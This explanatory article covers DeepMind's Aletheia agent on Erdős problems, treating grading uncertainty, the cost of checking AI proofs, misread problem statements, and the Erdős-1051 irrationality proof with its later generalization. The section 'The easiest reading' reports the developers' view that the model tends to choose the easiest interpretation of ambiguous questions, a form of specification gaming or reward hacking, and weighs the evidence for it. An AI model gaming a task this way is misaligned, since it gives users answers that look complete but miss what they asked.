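In both cases, experts read the same proof and disagreed about how much detail it needed. Mathematicians often disagree this way about each other's papers, and the author normally fills in the missing detail when asked. DeepMind's graders didn't question the model during the FirstProof test because they wanted its answers to be free of human help, so a gap that an author might have filled in an afternoon could decide the verdict.

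This makes the exact percentages less certain than they look. It probably doesn't change the overall result, since graders would have to disagree about dozens of proofs to make the number of flawed answers, 137, small. But the group of 13 is small enough for one or two borderline verdicts to matter.

### What the grading couldn't show

Accepted answers received much more scrutiny than rejected ones. Specialists studied them, outside experts saw them, and after publication anyone could look for mistakes. Feng and colleagues reported on 5 February that every reduction in their counts since the last stage of checking had come from problems with the literature, not incorrect proofs. That is good evidence that the accepted proofs are sound, but it doesn't apply to the 185 answers that the quick screening set aside. Feng and colleagues report no second reading of those.

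The grading of Erdős-1051 suggests that a good answer could have been wrongly rejected at that stage. One of the five graders rejected the answer. If only one of the five, chosen at random, had screened it, it would have had a one-in-five chance of rejection, and the result that Feng and colleagues value most might never have reached a specialist. Rereading a random sample of the rejected answers would give some idea of how often good answers were rejected.

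The 488 attempts that Aletheia's own verifier didn't pass are harder to assess, and even a fair-sized sample might not settle much. If specialists had read 50 of them at random and found nothing good, they could be about 95% confident, by a common statistical rule, that no more than 6% of the 488 were good. That could still mean 29 good answers, over twice as many as the whole run is known to have produced. To rule out 13 or more missed answers with the same confidence, they would have to read more than 100 attempts.

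DeepMind did not disclose how many hours people spent on the grading or how much computing the run used. The figures of 16 and 53 candidates per success count how many answers people read, and reading one might take ten minutes if the proof was obviously broken or several days if it was subtle. In the FirstProof paper, Feng and colleagues give the computing used for each answer only as a multiple of the amount used to solve Erdős-1051. Every FirstProof answer took more than that, and Problem 7 took at least ten times more than anything they had seen before. But they don't give the amount for Erdős-1051 itself, in dollars or any other unit. In May 2026, another DeepMind team said its own search cost a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine.

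### The hidden cost of checking

Feng and colleagues reported the failures prominently in their paper on the advice of Terence Tao, who wrote in a January post that the lack of negative results was one of the biggest biases in judging AI tools. Unlike the usual coverage, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported both a new success on Erdős-281 and the low success rate from the public log.

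Feng and colleagues use their counts to criticize the usual evidence that AI is "accelerating science", though they don't say whether the claim is true. That evidence consists of cases where an AI did something faster than a person would have. It leaves out the time people spend checking output that turns out to be wrong and finding subtle errors that the AI introduced. Even when the mathematics is right, somebody has to search the literature in case the AI has reproduced another person's work without credit.

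Suppose, for illustration, that each quick reading took one hour. The 212 readings would then come to about 16 hours for each meaningfully correct answer and 53 for each apparently new one, not counting the specialists' work. To save time overall, each result would have to spare mathematicians more hours than it took to identify. That may be difficult here, because Feng and colleagues think the right expert could easily have settled any of the four questions with apparently new answers, except possibly Erdős-1051.

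Judging the AI against the hours an expert would need for one solved problem is too harsh, because the AI also helped to find the problems worth an expert's attention. The right expert had never got round to solving it, and nobody knew which of the 700 problems were easy. Asking a suitable specialist to look at each one would also have taken an enormous amount of time. Feng and colleagues similarly say that AI could speed up the parts of mathematics held back by a shortage of attention, if it becomes more reliable.

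The checking also delayed the announcement. The team had decided to finish the checks before announcing anything, and submitted its paper on 29 January, just over seven weeks after the eight-day run ended. In the meantime, other people independently obtained results on five of the 13 problems.

Mathematicians who worked on other AI proofs describe the same burden. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says that AI models together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems in the first round of FirstProof, but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Models misquote published results, and they sometimes make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, where it's easy to miss.

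Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of FirstProof's organizers, said the round had taught them how difficult such answers are to check. This is partly because models make different errors from people. Referees learn to trust an author who uses difficult terms correctly, but a model can do that and still make a mistake that no person who knew those terms would make. For the second round, the organizers planned to hire anonymous reviewers, paid from grants and donations by AI companies. Those payments would at least put a price on checking, which DeepMind's figures leave out.

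DeepMind's team could call on specialists, but most people who use AI on Erdős problems can't. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he was seeing many more AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages from people without the background to verify them. In some cases an AI has generated the proof, checked it and written the paper, and "no human is going to read it". Whoever runs the website then has to check the work, or nobody does.

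Feng and colleagues are nonetheless optimistic that the balance will improve. The FirstProof results give some support for this. Most experts accepted nine of Aletheia's 12 answers there, so readers went through fewer than two answers for each success. Still, at least two mathematicians assessed each problem, and seven assessed Problem 8. More accurate proofs also wouldn't remove the need to search the literature, which was the slowest part of the work on the Erdős answers. FirstProof avoided most of that search because its organizers had chosen the questions from their own unpublished research.

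## Fifty correct answers to the wrong question

Aletheia produced 63 valid proofs in the December run, but 50 of them answered questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask. A small change in a problem's wording, such as a different definition or a missing size limit, can turn a hard question into an easy one. Feng and colleagues call the 50 answers "mathematically vacuous". The misreading often made the problem trivial, but the team sometimes had to work hard to find out what had gone wrong.

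### How the misreadings arose

Feng and colleagues attribute most of the misreadings to prompts that left out definitions given on Bloom's site. In the other cases, the problem statement had a subtle error or omission, introduced either on the website or in Erdős's own papers, that made the problem too easy.

"Completeness" is one of the terms Aletheia confused. In a common usage, a set of whole numbers is complete if every large enough whole number is a sum of different members of the set. It is strongly complete if it stays complete when any finite number of members are removed. The powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) are complete, because every whole number can be written in binary. But they aren't strongly complete, because if you remove 1, every sum is even.

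If Erdős meant the strong sense and Aletheia assumed the weak one, a correct proof that a set is complete leaves his question open. But a correct proof that the set is *not* complete would still answer it, since a set that fails the weaker test also fails the stronger one.

Anyone can look up a definition on Bloom's site, but a faulty statement is harder to notice, because the reader has to compare it with older papers or know the field well enough to sense that something is missing. In his 1995 paper *Some of my Favourite Problems in Number Theory, Combinatorics, and Geometry*, Erdős wrote, "I cannot avoid repetition". He published many of his problems several times, and each time he might have left out a condition.

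### Erdős-124: a warning two days before the run

On 30 November 2025, mathematicians were already discussing an AI proof with this kind of defect. Boris Alexeev had given Erdős-124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for writing proofs in Lean, and it had found a proof within hours.

The problem concerns lists of different whole numbers, called bases, that are each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For any such list, is every large enough whole number a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once? With 3, 4 and 7, one such sum is 25 = 3² + 4².

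The problem's difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power of each base (d⁰ = 1). If it does, a known result, Brown's criterion, solves the problem. The powers are first put in one list in increasing order, which for 3, 4 and 7 is 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Brown's criterion guarantees that every positive whole number is a sum of entries from such a list if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1.

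To check this condition, let x be any entry. For each base d, let d^e be the first power of d that is at least x. The powers of d before x add up to 1 + d + … + d^(e−1) = (d^e − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1 over all the bases, the earlier entries total at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires.

Without the 1s, the argument fails. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then begins with 3, and 1, 2, 5, 6 and 8 can't be made from it. It is much harder to determine whether every *large enough* number is still a sum. For that to be true, the bases must also have no common factor, because if they were all even, every sum would be even too. This harder version resembles strong completeness in that it removes the smallest members of the set.

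Bloom explained the history in a forum thread started by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. The harder version, to which Aristotle's proof appears to contribute nothing, comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. The easier version comes from two fairly obscure problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the easier version in at least one source, but he suspected that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and "simply miswrote" it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a similar explanation from Tao, that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis".

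Bloom called his theory pure speculation and mentioned a reason to doubt it. If Erdős and his co-authors had known the easy argument, they would probably have included it in the 1996 paper, but it isn't there. So Erdős may have wanted an answer to the easy version and missed a short proof. Bloom admitted that he had put the problem on the site and never tried it himself.

### Erdős-75: a missing condition

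Feng and colleagues describe a subtler case from their own run, Erdős-75, which is about colouring graphs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two linked points share a colour. An independent set is a group of points with no links among them. All the points of one colour form an independent set, so if k colours are enough for n points, at least one colour covers n/k points or more.

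Some infinite graphs need infinitely many colours, and infinities come in different sizes. The set of whole numbers has size ℵ₀ (aleph-null), and the next size up is ℵ₁. As worded on Bloom's site, Erdős-75 asks for a graph that has chromatic number ℵ₁ but whose finite parts are easy to colour. More exactly, for every ε > 0 and all large enough n, any n of its points should include an independent set (points no two of which are joined) of more than n^(1−ε) points.

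Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Choose any function f on the whole numbers, however fast it grows. Then there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every part that needs k or more colours, for k at least 3, has at least f(k − 3) points. The rest of the proof takes a few lines:

1. Let f(x) be 2^(2^x), which grows extremely fast.
2. Take n points of the resulting graph and suppose they need k colours. Then n is at least 2^(2^(k−3)).
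3. Taking logarithms to base 2 twice shows that k is at most log log n + 3.
4. Some colour therefore covers at least n/(log log n + 3) points, and these form an independent set.

Since log log n grows far more slowly than any power of n, this eventually exceeds n^(1−ε). For ε = 0.1, it does so once n reaches about a billion. Feng and colleagues remark that a much slower-growing function would have worked.

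They also describe the proof as an immediate consequence of a result that experts already knew. Lambie-Hanson's theorem also answers Erdős-110, another problem in Bloom's database, which asks whether some function F(n) limits how many points a part of a graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ needs in order to require n colours. Bloom's page for that problem, as republished on primereboot.pages.dev, credits Lambie-Hanson with the counterexample.

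Aletheia's proof was valid and the theorem it used was real. The team had to consult outside experts to discover that Erdős had meant a different question. Bloom's site had copied the statement accurately from the 1995 paper, but Erdős's wording there was flawed because it didn't limit the size of the graph. A graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ must have at least ℵ₁ points but may have many more, and the theorem as Aletheia used it doesn't restrict the number.

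Feng and colleagues give the corrected wording for a stronger form of the question, which Erdős suggested in the same paper. In this form, any n points must include an independent set containing at least some fixed fraction of them. The corrected statement requires the graph to have exactly ℵ₁ points, but the sentence introducing it mistakenly applies this requirement to the part with n points instead of to the whole graph.

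#### The stronger version

Another of DeepMind's internal models answered the stronger question without the size condition, and its solution shows how much that condition matters. The solution uses a "shift graph", whose points are pairs (x, y) of elements from an ordered collection D, with x before y. Two pairs are linked whenever the second element of one is the first element of the other, as with (1, 2) and (2, 3).

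Any n points of a shift graph include an independent set of at least n/4 points. To see why, flip a coin for every element of D that appears in the n pairs, and keep a pair (x, y) only if x came up heads and y came up tails. No two kept pairs are linked, because a link between (x, y) and (y, z) would require y to be both tails and heads. Each pair has a one-in-four chance of being kept, so the average number kept is n/4, and at least one outcome of the coin flips must keep that many or more.

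The model then had to choose D so that the graph's chromatic number is exactly ℵ₁. It took a collection with one element for each sequence of 0s and 1s of length ℵ₁, 2^ℵ₁ in all. The colour of a pair (x, y) consists of the first place where the two sequences differ and x's digit there. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same colour, x and y would have the same digit at a place where they differ. So linked pairs always get different colours, and the colouring uses only ℵ₁ colours.

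The proof uses a theorem of Erdős and Rado to show that ℵ₀ colours aren't enough. If D has more than 2^ℵ₀ elements, any colouring of its pairs with ℵ₀ colours leaves three elements x, y and z, in that order, whose pairs all have the same colour. But (x, y) and (y, z) are linked, so the colouring breaks the rule.

This argument requires 2^ℵ₁ to be larger than 2^ℵ₀, which the standard axioms of mathematics don't guarantee. The model's output contained an invalid step in this part of the proof, which Feng and colleagues repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, the statement that 2^ℵ₀ equals ℵ₁. Since 2^ℵ₁ is always larger than ℵ₁, the theorem then applies. If 2^ℵ₁ and 2^ℵ₀ were equal, the argument would fail, because each element of D could have its own sequence of length ℵ₀ and the same colouring method would need only ℵ₀ colours.

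The finished graph has 2^ℵ₁ points, more than Erdős meant to allow, and the construction fails if the graph is trimmed to ℵ₁ points. Any ℵ₁ of its points involve at most ℵ₁ elements of D. Under the continuum hypothesis, there are enough sequences of length ℵ₀ to label them all, so again ℵ₀ colours suffice.

Feng and colleagues add that this solution was essentially present in a 1982 paper by Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi, which the model didn't cite. According to primereboot.pages.dev's *Problem #75*, the three first posed the problem in that same paper. Erdős is unlikely to have deliberately asked in 1995 for something they had essentially proved 13 years earlier. A reader who knew the 1982 paper could have seen that the wording was wrong, but checking the model's proof line by line would have given no reason to suspect it.

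### The easiest reading

In their broader paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues describe a more general weakness. Whenever a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would find it obviously unintended. They compare this to "specification gaming" and "reward hacking", machine-learning terms for systems that satisfy the literal wording of an objective but not its purpose, or that earn a high training score by a route their designers didn't want.

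A missing definition and a preference for easy readings are compatible explanations, though the second sounds less innocent. The missing definition creates the ambiguity, and the preference would determine how the model resolves it. Without that preference, one might expect Aletheia to choose the intended reading fairly often.

The 50 answers are weak evidence of a preference for easy readings, though, because people saw only the answers that passed the verifier. Suppose 100 problems each have a hard intended reading and an easy unintended one, and the model picks either with equal probability. If it can prove 2% of the hard readings and 60% of the easy ones, it will produce about one proof of an intended statement and 30 of unintended ones. The accepted answers would then look like systematic gaming even though the model chose at random. These percentages are invented, but any filter that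 keeps only finished proofs will favour easy readings. Aletheia's repeated attempts probably strengthen the effect, since a failed attempt at the hard reading gives the agent another chance at the easy one.

Rerunning the problems with Bloom's definitions in every prompt would help separate the two explanations. If the misreadings mostly disappeared, missing information would be the main cause. If Aletheia found other loopholes, the comparison with reward hacking would look much stronger.

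FirstProof's organizers had good reason to make their questions precise, and graders marked only one of Aletheia's 12 answers on that test as "misinterpreted". That answer was to Problem 5, which the agent's other run solved correctly. On the Erdős problems, 50 of the 200 answers with a clear verdict did not address the intended question. The gap suggests that clear statements prevent many misreadings, although the agent had also improved by the time of FirstProof.

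On Erdős-75, Aletheia answered the question as written, and a person given only that text would have done the same, so the case doesn't fit the description of gaming. Missing conventions therefore seem the better-supported explanation for the 50 answers as a group. The preference for easy readings is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly the team's impressions from reading the output.

### What a Lean proof would settle

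Lean had checked every step of Aristotle's proof of Erdős-124, but people still had to decide which problem it solved. According to Mindplex, Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page". The statement did match the page, but Erdős's idea had been written down in his own papers and then on Bloom's website before it was coded in Lean. Lean can check the proof only against that final coded statement.

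Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, anticipated this in the thread that Nguyễn started. He wrote that before "everyone goes crazy", somebody who cares about Erdős problems should confirm that the statement is correct. He also wanted someone to check that nobody had already published a solution.

Formal verification can help with misread conventions, although Feng and colleagues conclude that it "cannot help with any of these difficulties", by which they mean misread or faulty statements, literature searches and uncredited borrowing. Lean doesn't accept ambiguous terms, so whoever writes the statement has to choose a definition. In Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of Lean statements, a number k sets the smallest power the sums may use. The case k = 0, which allows 1s, and the case k ≠ 0 are separate theorems. Anyone who can read Lean can see that Aristotle solved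 the first.

If a person who knows Bloom's conventions writes the Lean statement in advance, an AI can't substitute an easier definition. But an AI that writes its own statement can include a misreading in the code, and somebody then has to find it. DeepMind's team would have had to do this checking for many of the 700 problems, which is partly why it didn't translate the answers into Lean.

Lean would also have rejected the invalid step in the stronger version of Erdős-75 until somebody supplied the missing assumption. But if somebody had copied the problem from Bloom's page into Lean, the Lean version would have lacked the size condition too. Lean could then have accepted both the repaired proof and Aletheia's proof of the original question.

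### Repairing the statements

Feng and colleagues wrote they would propose revised statements for the 50 problems. It isn't clear that they ever published them as a set. A copy of the Erdős-75 page on primereboot.pages.dev still lacks the condition on the number of points, but it may date from before DeepMind's paper.

Bloom's site revised Erdős-124. By 13 January 2026, according to another copy on primereboot.pages.dev, the page contained two questions, the second of which required bases with no common factor. The page credited Aristotle and Alexeev with a "simple positive proof" of the first.

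Reader comments have led to similar corrections. Erdős-918 asks about a very large infinite graph in which every part of a certain smaller infinite size needs fewer colours than the whole. In a 1969 paper, Erdős required each of those parts to have a chromatic number of exactly ℵ₀. But a part of a graph may leave out links, and a part with no links needs only one colour, so no graph can meet that requirement. According to primereboot.pages.dev, a commenter called louisd noticed this, and the page now follows a 1968 paper by Erdős and Hajnal that asks for *at most* ℵ₀ colours.

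An AI's answer with no mathematical value can therefore still help the database if it exposes a fault in the statement, but not if it merely confuses two definitions from Bloom's site. On 2 December 2025, the day DeepMind's run began, Joseph Myers suggested in Nguyễn's thread that researchers test an AI on a whole collection of Lean statements and report the successes, the failures and every problem where the AI had revealed a faulty statement. DeepMind's paper gives totals for the successes and failures, and it works through the fault in Erdős-75. A list of the other faulty statements would let Bloom fix them before another AI system tries to solve them.

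## Erdős-1051: the result of most mathematical interest

Erdős-1051 has a precise statement, and nobody seems to have disputed what Erdős meant. The question is whether a certain kind of sum of infinitely many fractions is always irrational, meaning it never equals a fraction p/q of whole numbers. Aletheia answered yes. This is the only answer from the December run that Feng and colleagues describe as growing into a research paper.

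### The question

Take positive whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < …, multiply each one by the next, and add up the reciprocals:

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

If aₙ = n, the sum of 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) is 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + …. Each fraction 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so everything cancels except the 1 at the start, and the sum is 1, which is rational.

If aₙ = 2^(2^n), the numbers are 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and the fractions are 1/2^6, 1/2^12, 1/2^24, 1/2^48 and so on. In binary, the sum has a 1 in places 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on after the point, and 0 everywhere else. Because the gaps between the 1s keep doubling, the digits never settle into a repeating cycle, which a rational number's digits always do, so the sum is irrational.

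Erdős-1051 asks whether fast growth guarantees this. The growth condition is lim inf aₙ^(1/2^n) > 1, which means that for some fixed c greater than 1, aₙ is at least c^(2^n) from some point on. The sequence aₙ = 2^(2^n) meets the condition because its 2^n-th root is always 2, while aₙ = n fails it because its 2^n-th root approaches 1.

*Irrationality of rapidly converging series* (Barreto, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a 1980 problem book by Erdős and Ronald Graham. They wrote that the growth condition "should be enough", that irrationality is not too hard to prove if the numbers grow rapidly enough, and that they would like to know the strongest theorem of this type. Eight years later, Erdős began *On the Irrationality of Certain Series* by admitting that a malicious reader might say he had wasted his years on such series. He repeated the question in that paper in two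 sentences, as one of many.

The guess was risky, because the same growth condition does not guarantee an irrational sum for plain reciprocals. In Sylvester's sequence, 2, 3, 7, 43, 1807, …, each number after the first is one more than the product of all the earlier ones. The sequence grows roughly like 1.26^(2^n), so it meets the condition, but its reciprocals have running totals of 1/2, 5/6, 41/42, 1805/1806, …, which converge to 1. In Erdős-1051 each denominator is a product of two terms, so the sum converges faster, and the question is whether that is enough to make it irrational.

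### The proof

The main tool is an old argument. If a sum equals p/q, then subtracting the first few fractions and multiplying what remains by q and by every aₙ that appears in them gives a positive whole number, which must be at least 1. With aₙ = 2^(2^n), the product of the first three numbers is 2^14, and the fractions from the third on add up to about 1/2^24. Multiplying these gives about 1/2^10, so q would have to be at least about 1,000. One term later, q would have to be over 260,000. This bound grows without limit, so no fixed q can satisfy it and the sum is irrational.

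This works directly for any sequence in which each term is at least a fixed multiple of the square of the one before. But the growth condition in Erdős-1051 sets only a minimum, so a sequence can jump far above it and then increase by 1 at a time until the minimum catches up. During this slow growth, the product of the terms becomes enormous while the remaining sum hardly shrinks, so the simple argument fails.

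The proof that Feng and colleagues printed, which comes from the run they substituted after the graders' dispute, gets round this in two stages. If the sum were rational, the sequence couldn't make big jumps, so it would have to grow smoothly. Smooth growth then makes the remaining sum too small for a rational number. In detail:

1. **Drop the first number.** From the second term on, every term is at least 2. Call these terms b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. The fraction lost, 1/(a₁a₂), is rational, so the old sum is rational exactly when the new one is. Renumbering squares the limit in the growth condition, which therefore stays above 1.

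2. **Suppose the new sum is p/q.** Let Pₙ be the product b₁b₂…bₙ, with P₀ = 1, and let Rₙ be the remaining sum, starting with 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁). Put Kₙ = qPₙRₙ. Since Rₙ is p/q minus the first n − 1 fractions, and Pₙ contains both factors of each of their denominators, Kₙ is a whole number. It is positive, so it is at least 1. Hence Rₙ ≥ 1/(qPₙ).

3. **Find an upper limit for the remaining sum.** Neighbouring terms differ by at least 1, so 1/(bₖbₖ₊₁) is at most 1/bₖ − 1/bₖ₊₁. Adding these differences from k = n + 1 onwards cancels nearly everything, as it did for aₙ = n, and leaves Rₙ₊₁ ≤ 1/bₙ₊₁. Multiplying by qPₙ₊₁ gives Kₙ₊₁ ≤ qPₙ.

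4. **Rule out big jumps.** By definition, Rₙ = 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁) + Rₙ₊₁. Multiplying by qPₙ₊₁ turns this into bₙ₊₁Kₙ = qPₙ₋₁ + Kₙ₊₁. The left side is at least bₙ₊₁, and the right side is at most qPₙ₋₁ + qPₙ. Since bₙ is at least 2, Pₙ₋₁ is at most half of Pₙ. So bₙ₊₁ ≤ (3/2)qPₙ.

5. **Show that the growth is smooth.** Write C for (3/2)q. Then Pₙ₊₁ ≤ CPₙ², and so CPₙ₊₁ ≤ (CPₙ)². This means that (CPₙ)^(1/2^n) never rises as n increases. It never falls below 1 either, so it approaches a limit, Π. Since C^(1/2^n) approaches 1, Pₙ^(1/2^n) also approaches Π. Each bₙ is Pₙ/Pₙ₋₁, so bₙ^(1/2^n) approaches Π/√Π, which is √Π. Call this limit L. By the growth condition, L > 1.

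6. **Derive the contradiction.** Choose any D between 1 and L. For all large k, bₖ is at least D^(2^k), so bₖbₖ₊₁ is at least D^(3 × 2^k). The fractions shrink so quickly that, for large n, Rₙ is at most 2/D^(3 × 2^n). But Rₙ is also at least 1/(qPₙ), so Pₙ ≥ D^(3 × 2^n)/(2q). Taking 2^n-th roots and letting n grow gives Π ≥ D³. Since D can be as close to L as one likes, Π ≥ L³. But Π = L², so L² ≥ L³ and L ≤ 1, which contradicts L > 1.

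The terms must be whole numbers so that Kₙ is a whole number, and strictly increasing because the cancellation in step 3 relies on gaps of at least 1. The growth condition is needed only to make L greater than 1. Without it, a rational sum need not lead to a contradiction. For example, if aₙ = n, the first five steps give L = 1, and L² ≥ L³ holds.

The printed argument starts by using the growth condition to find a point after which every term is at least 2. The growth condition isn't needed for this, because an increasing sequence of positive whole numbers reaches 2 by its second term.

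### The error and the Lean proof

The minor error in the raw output was in step 3, which used < where only ≤ is justified. For neighbouring terms 10 and 11, for example, 1/(10 × 11) equals 1/10 − 1/11. Feng and colleagues corrected the signs, and the rest of the proof needs only ≤.

Asher mentioned Barreto's Lean translation of the solution in the first message of the forum thread, on 31 January 2026. The Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051* numbers the terms from 0 instead of 1. This only changes the limit in the growth condition to its square or square root, so it can't affect whether the limit is greater than 1. There is therefore no sign of the mismatch between a coded statement and the intended problem that complicated Erdős-124.

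### How much of the argument was already known

Feng and colleagues "tentatively believe" that Aletheia's solution to Erdős-1051 is an early example of an AI resolving, on its own, a slightly non-trivial Erdős problem of mild wider interest. They found no human argument that seemed to have directly inspired the solution, though they recognize in it the classical idea of moving to the tail of the series and applying Mahler's criterion.

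Step 2 relies on Mahler's criterion. Suppose we have a sum of fractions and, for each N, choose a whole number that clears the denominators of the first N of them. If the sum is rational, then this number times the remaining sum can't get arbitrarily close to 0. Barreto and colleagues point out that the idea goes back at least to Fourier's proof that e is irrational, published in 1815. Since e = 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! + …, multiplying by N! clears the denominators of the terms up to 1/N!. N! times the remaining sum is 1/(N + 1) + 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)) + …, which is less than 1/N and so shrinks to 0.

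Any specialist would have tried this criterion first. The less routine part of the printed proof is using the criterion twice, first to rule out big jumps and then to finish the argument.

Earlier theorems came close to the result. Feng and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Ondřej Kolouch and Lukáš Novotný on closely related problems, and Barreto and colleagues discuss two other results:

- In 1975, Erdős proved that a sum of plain reciprocals 1/nₖ is irrational if nₖ^(1/2^k) has no upper limit and nₖ grows a little faster than k. One could apply this to the products aₙaₙ₊₁. But for aₙ = 2^(2^n), the 2^n-th root of the product is always 8, so the theorem doesn't apply even to this simple example.
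- In 2004, Jaroslav Hančl and Robert Tijdeman proved a theorem that covers the sum in Erdős-1051 under extra conditions. One is that a₁a₂…aₙ₋₂ must become negligible compared with aₙ₋₁aₙ. This fails if the sequence keeps jumping to some huge x and continuing with x + 1, x + 2, x + 3 and x + 4. The last two of these multiply to about x², but the three before them already multiply to about x³.

So the remaining gap was real but narrow. It consisted mainly of the irregular sequences, which the jump limit in the proof deals with. Barreto and colleagues looked for earlier theorems about sums of this form that depend only on growth, and found none.

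### From the answer to a paper

Aletheia's original output contained rough estimates, such as 1.7 < 2 and log x < x, that don't appear in the printed proof. The argument worked even with these loose bounds, so a stronger theorem could probably be proved. Barreto, Jiwon Kang, Sang-hyun Kim, Vjekoslav Kovač and Shengtong Zhang set out to prove one. Kovač, of the University of Zagreb, is the only one of the five who isn't also an author of DeepMind's Erdős paper. He had already published a paper with Terence Tao in 2025 on irrationality problems for similar series.

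Their paper of January 2026 opens with a record of who did what:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Solved Erdős-1051 | Aletheia |
| Weakened the growth condition and extended the result to products of any fixed number of neighbouring terms | The five authors |
| Proposed a version in which the factors have different powers | Deep Think |
| Proved that version under a stronger growth condition than the final one | Deep Think and Aletheia |
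| Found counterexamples showing that the condition for products of neighbours is optimal | The five authors |
| Weakened the conditions again, using ideas from Erdős's 1975 paper, and found more general counterexamples | The five authors |
| Wrote the paper | The five authors |

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* differs on one point. It includes a "human-AI interaction card", Feng and colleagues' short table of who asked, proposed and proved what. According to the card, the authors asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization", and Deep Think proposed the version with different powers but gave only "non-rigorous heuristics" for it. The card lists the authors as completing a rigorous proof and doesn't mention Aletheia after the original problem.

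Both accounts could be right if Deep Think's heuristics came first, an AI proof followed, and the card refers only to the proof of the final theorem. The card does simplify what happened. Feng and colleagues introduce these cards by saying the interactions were clean enough to summarize, but they found this one "too messy to replicate exactly" when they tried to repeat it with Deep Think alone.

According to all the records, Deep Think chose the direction of the generalization. This is a different kind of contribution from answering a question Erdős had already posed, because many variations were possible and most would have been of little interest. But the authors had already proved a generalization of their own before they asked Deep Think. They also found every counterexample, without which nobody would know whether the growth conditions could be weakened further.

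### The general theorem

For the sum in Erdős-1051, the paper replaces 2^n in the growth condition with φ^n, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The sum is irrational whenever aₙ^(1/φ^n) is unbounded. Erdős's condition is much stronger, because if aₙ is at least c^(2^n) for some c > 1, then aₙ^(1/φ^n) is at least c^((2/φ)^n), which grows without limit.

A rough calculation shows where the golden ratio comes from. When the sequence grows quickly, the remaining sum Rₙ is close to its first fraction, 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁). For a rational sum, the criterion then requires aₙ₊₁ to be at most about q times a₁a₂…aₙ₋₁. If the sequence grows as fast as this limit allows, aₙ₊₁ is roughly aₙ × aₙ₋₁, because the product gains one new factor, aₙ₋₁, at each step. Each term therefore has about as many digits as the two before it combined. This is the Fibonacci rule, so the number of digits grows by a factor of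 about 1.618, the golden ratio, at each step.

It is easy to build a sequence that grows at this rate and has a rational sum. One such sequence starts with 3 and 7, and each new term comes from subtracting 1 from the latest term, multiplying by the term before it, and adding 1. This gives 3, 7, 19, 127, 2395, …, and the sum 1/(3 × 7) + 1/(7 × 19) + 1/(19 × 127) + … equals 1/18. Subtracting the first fraction from 1/18 leaves 1/126, and subtracting the second leaves 1/2394. The remainder is always 1 divided by one less than a term of the sequence.

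For this sequence, aₙ^(1/φ^n) approaches a particular finite number. Barreto and colleagues prove more generally that for every number C greater than 1, some strictly increasing sequence has aₙ^(1/φ^n) approaching C and a rational sum. So requiring aₙ^(1/φ^n) to approach a limit larger than some finite number, however large, wouldn't guarantee an irrational sum.

Their construction gives each term a range of allowed values instead of a formula. The ranges are wide enough that if one term changes by 1, the later terms can offset the change in the sum. The possible sums therefore fill an interval, so some choice of terms gives a rational sum.

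The same pattern holds for products of d neighbouring terms, with the golden ratio replaced by the number ψ > 1 that satisfies ψ^d = ψ^(d−1) + 1. This number is 2 for plain reciprocals (d = 1), φ for pairs and about 1.466 for triples. The case d = 1 essentially recovers Erdős's 1975 theorem, and Sylvester's sequence is an example there of a sequence at the threshold with a rational sum.

The most general theorem allows each factor to have its own power and lets the numerators grow slowly. Its growth condition requires aₙ^(1/φ^n) to be unbounded but lets it fall by any amount between peaks, provided that aₙaₙ₊₁ is always at least n^(1+τ) for some fixed τ > 0. Every strictly increasing sequence of positive integers meets this last requirement, since aₙ is at least n.

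The proof adapts the method of Erdős's 1975 paper. It considers only the points where the sequence, adjusted for its expected growth, reaches a new high. At those points the next term is so large that the remaining sum, multiplied by the denominators so far, is close to 0. Mahler's criterion then rules out a rational sum, and in most cases the proof doesn't need to show that the sequence grows smoothly. Since Erdős's method extends to his and Graham's question, a specialist who went back to that paper might have settled it years ago. But the five authors found this route only after they knew that the answer was yes and had a good idea of what the strongest theorem should be.

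When every power is 0 or 1, the general theorem's growth condition is optimal, because the paper's counterexamples match it exactly. With other powers, there can be a wide gap between the condition and the counterexamples. For the sum of 1/(aₙ × aₙ₊₂² × aₙ₊₃), the theorem proves irrationality when the growth rate exceeds about 1.914 (the corresponding threshold for pairs is φ), but the counterexamples' rate is only about 1.345. The paper doesn't settle what happens in between.

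### Later work

Google DeepMind lists Erdős-1051 as solved by Aletheia and describes Barreto and colleagues' theorem as essentially a complete answer. None of the later work mentioned here reports an earlier solution, which is some reassurance because the team had to withdraw many other claims of novelty.

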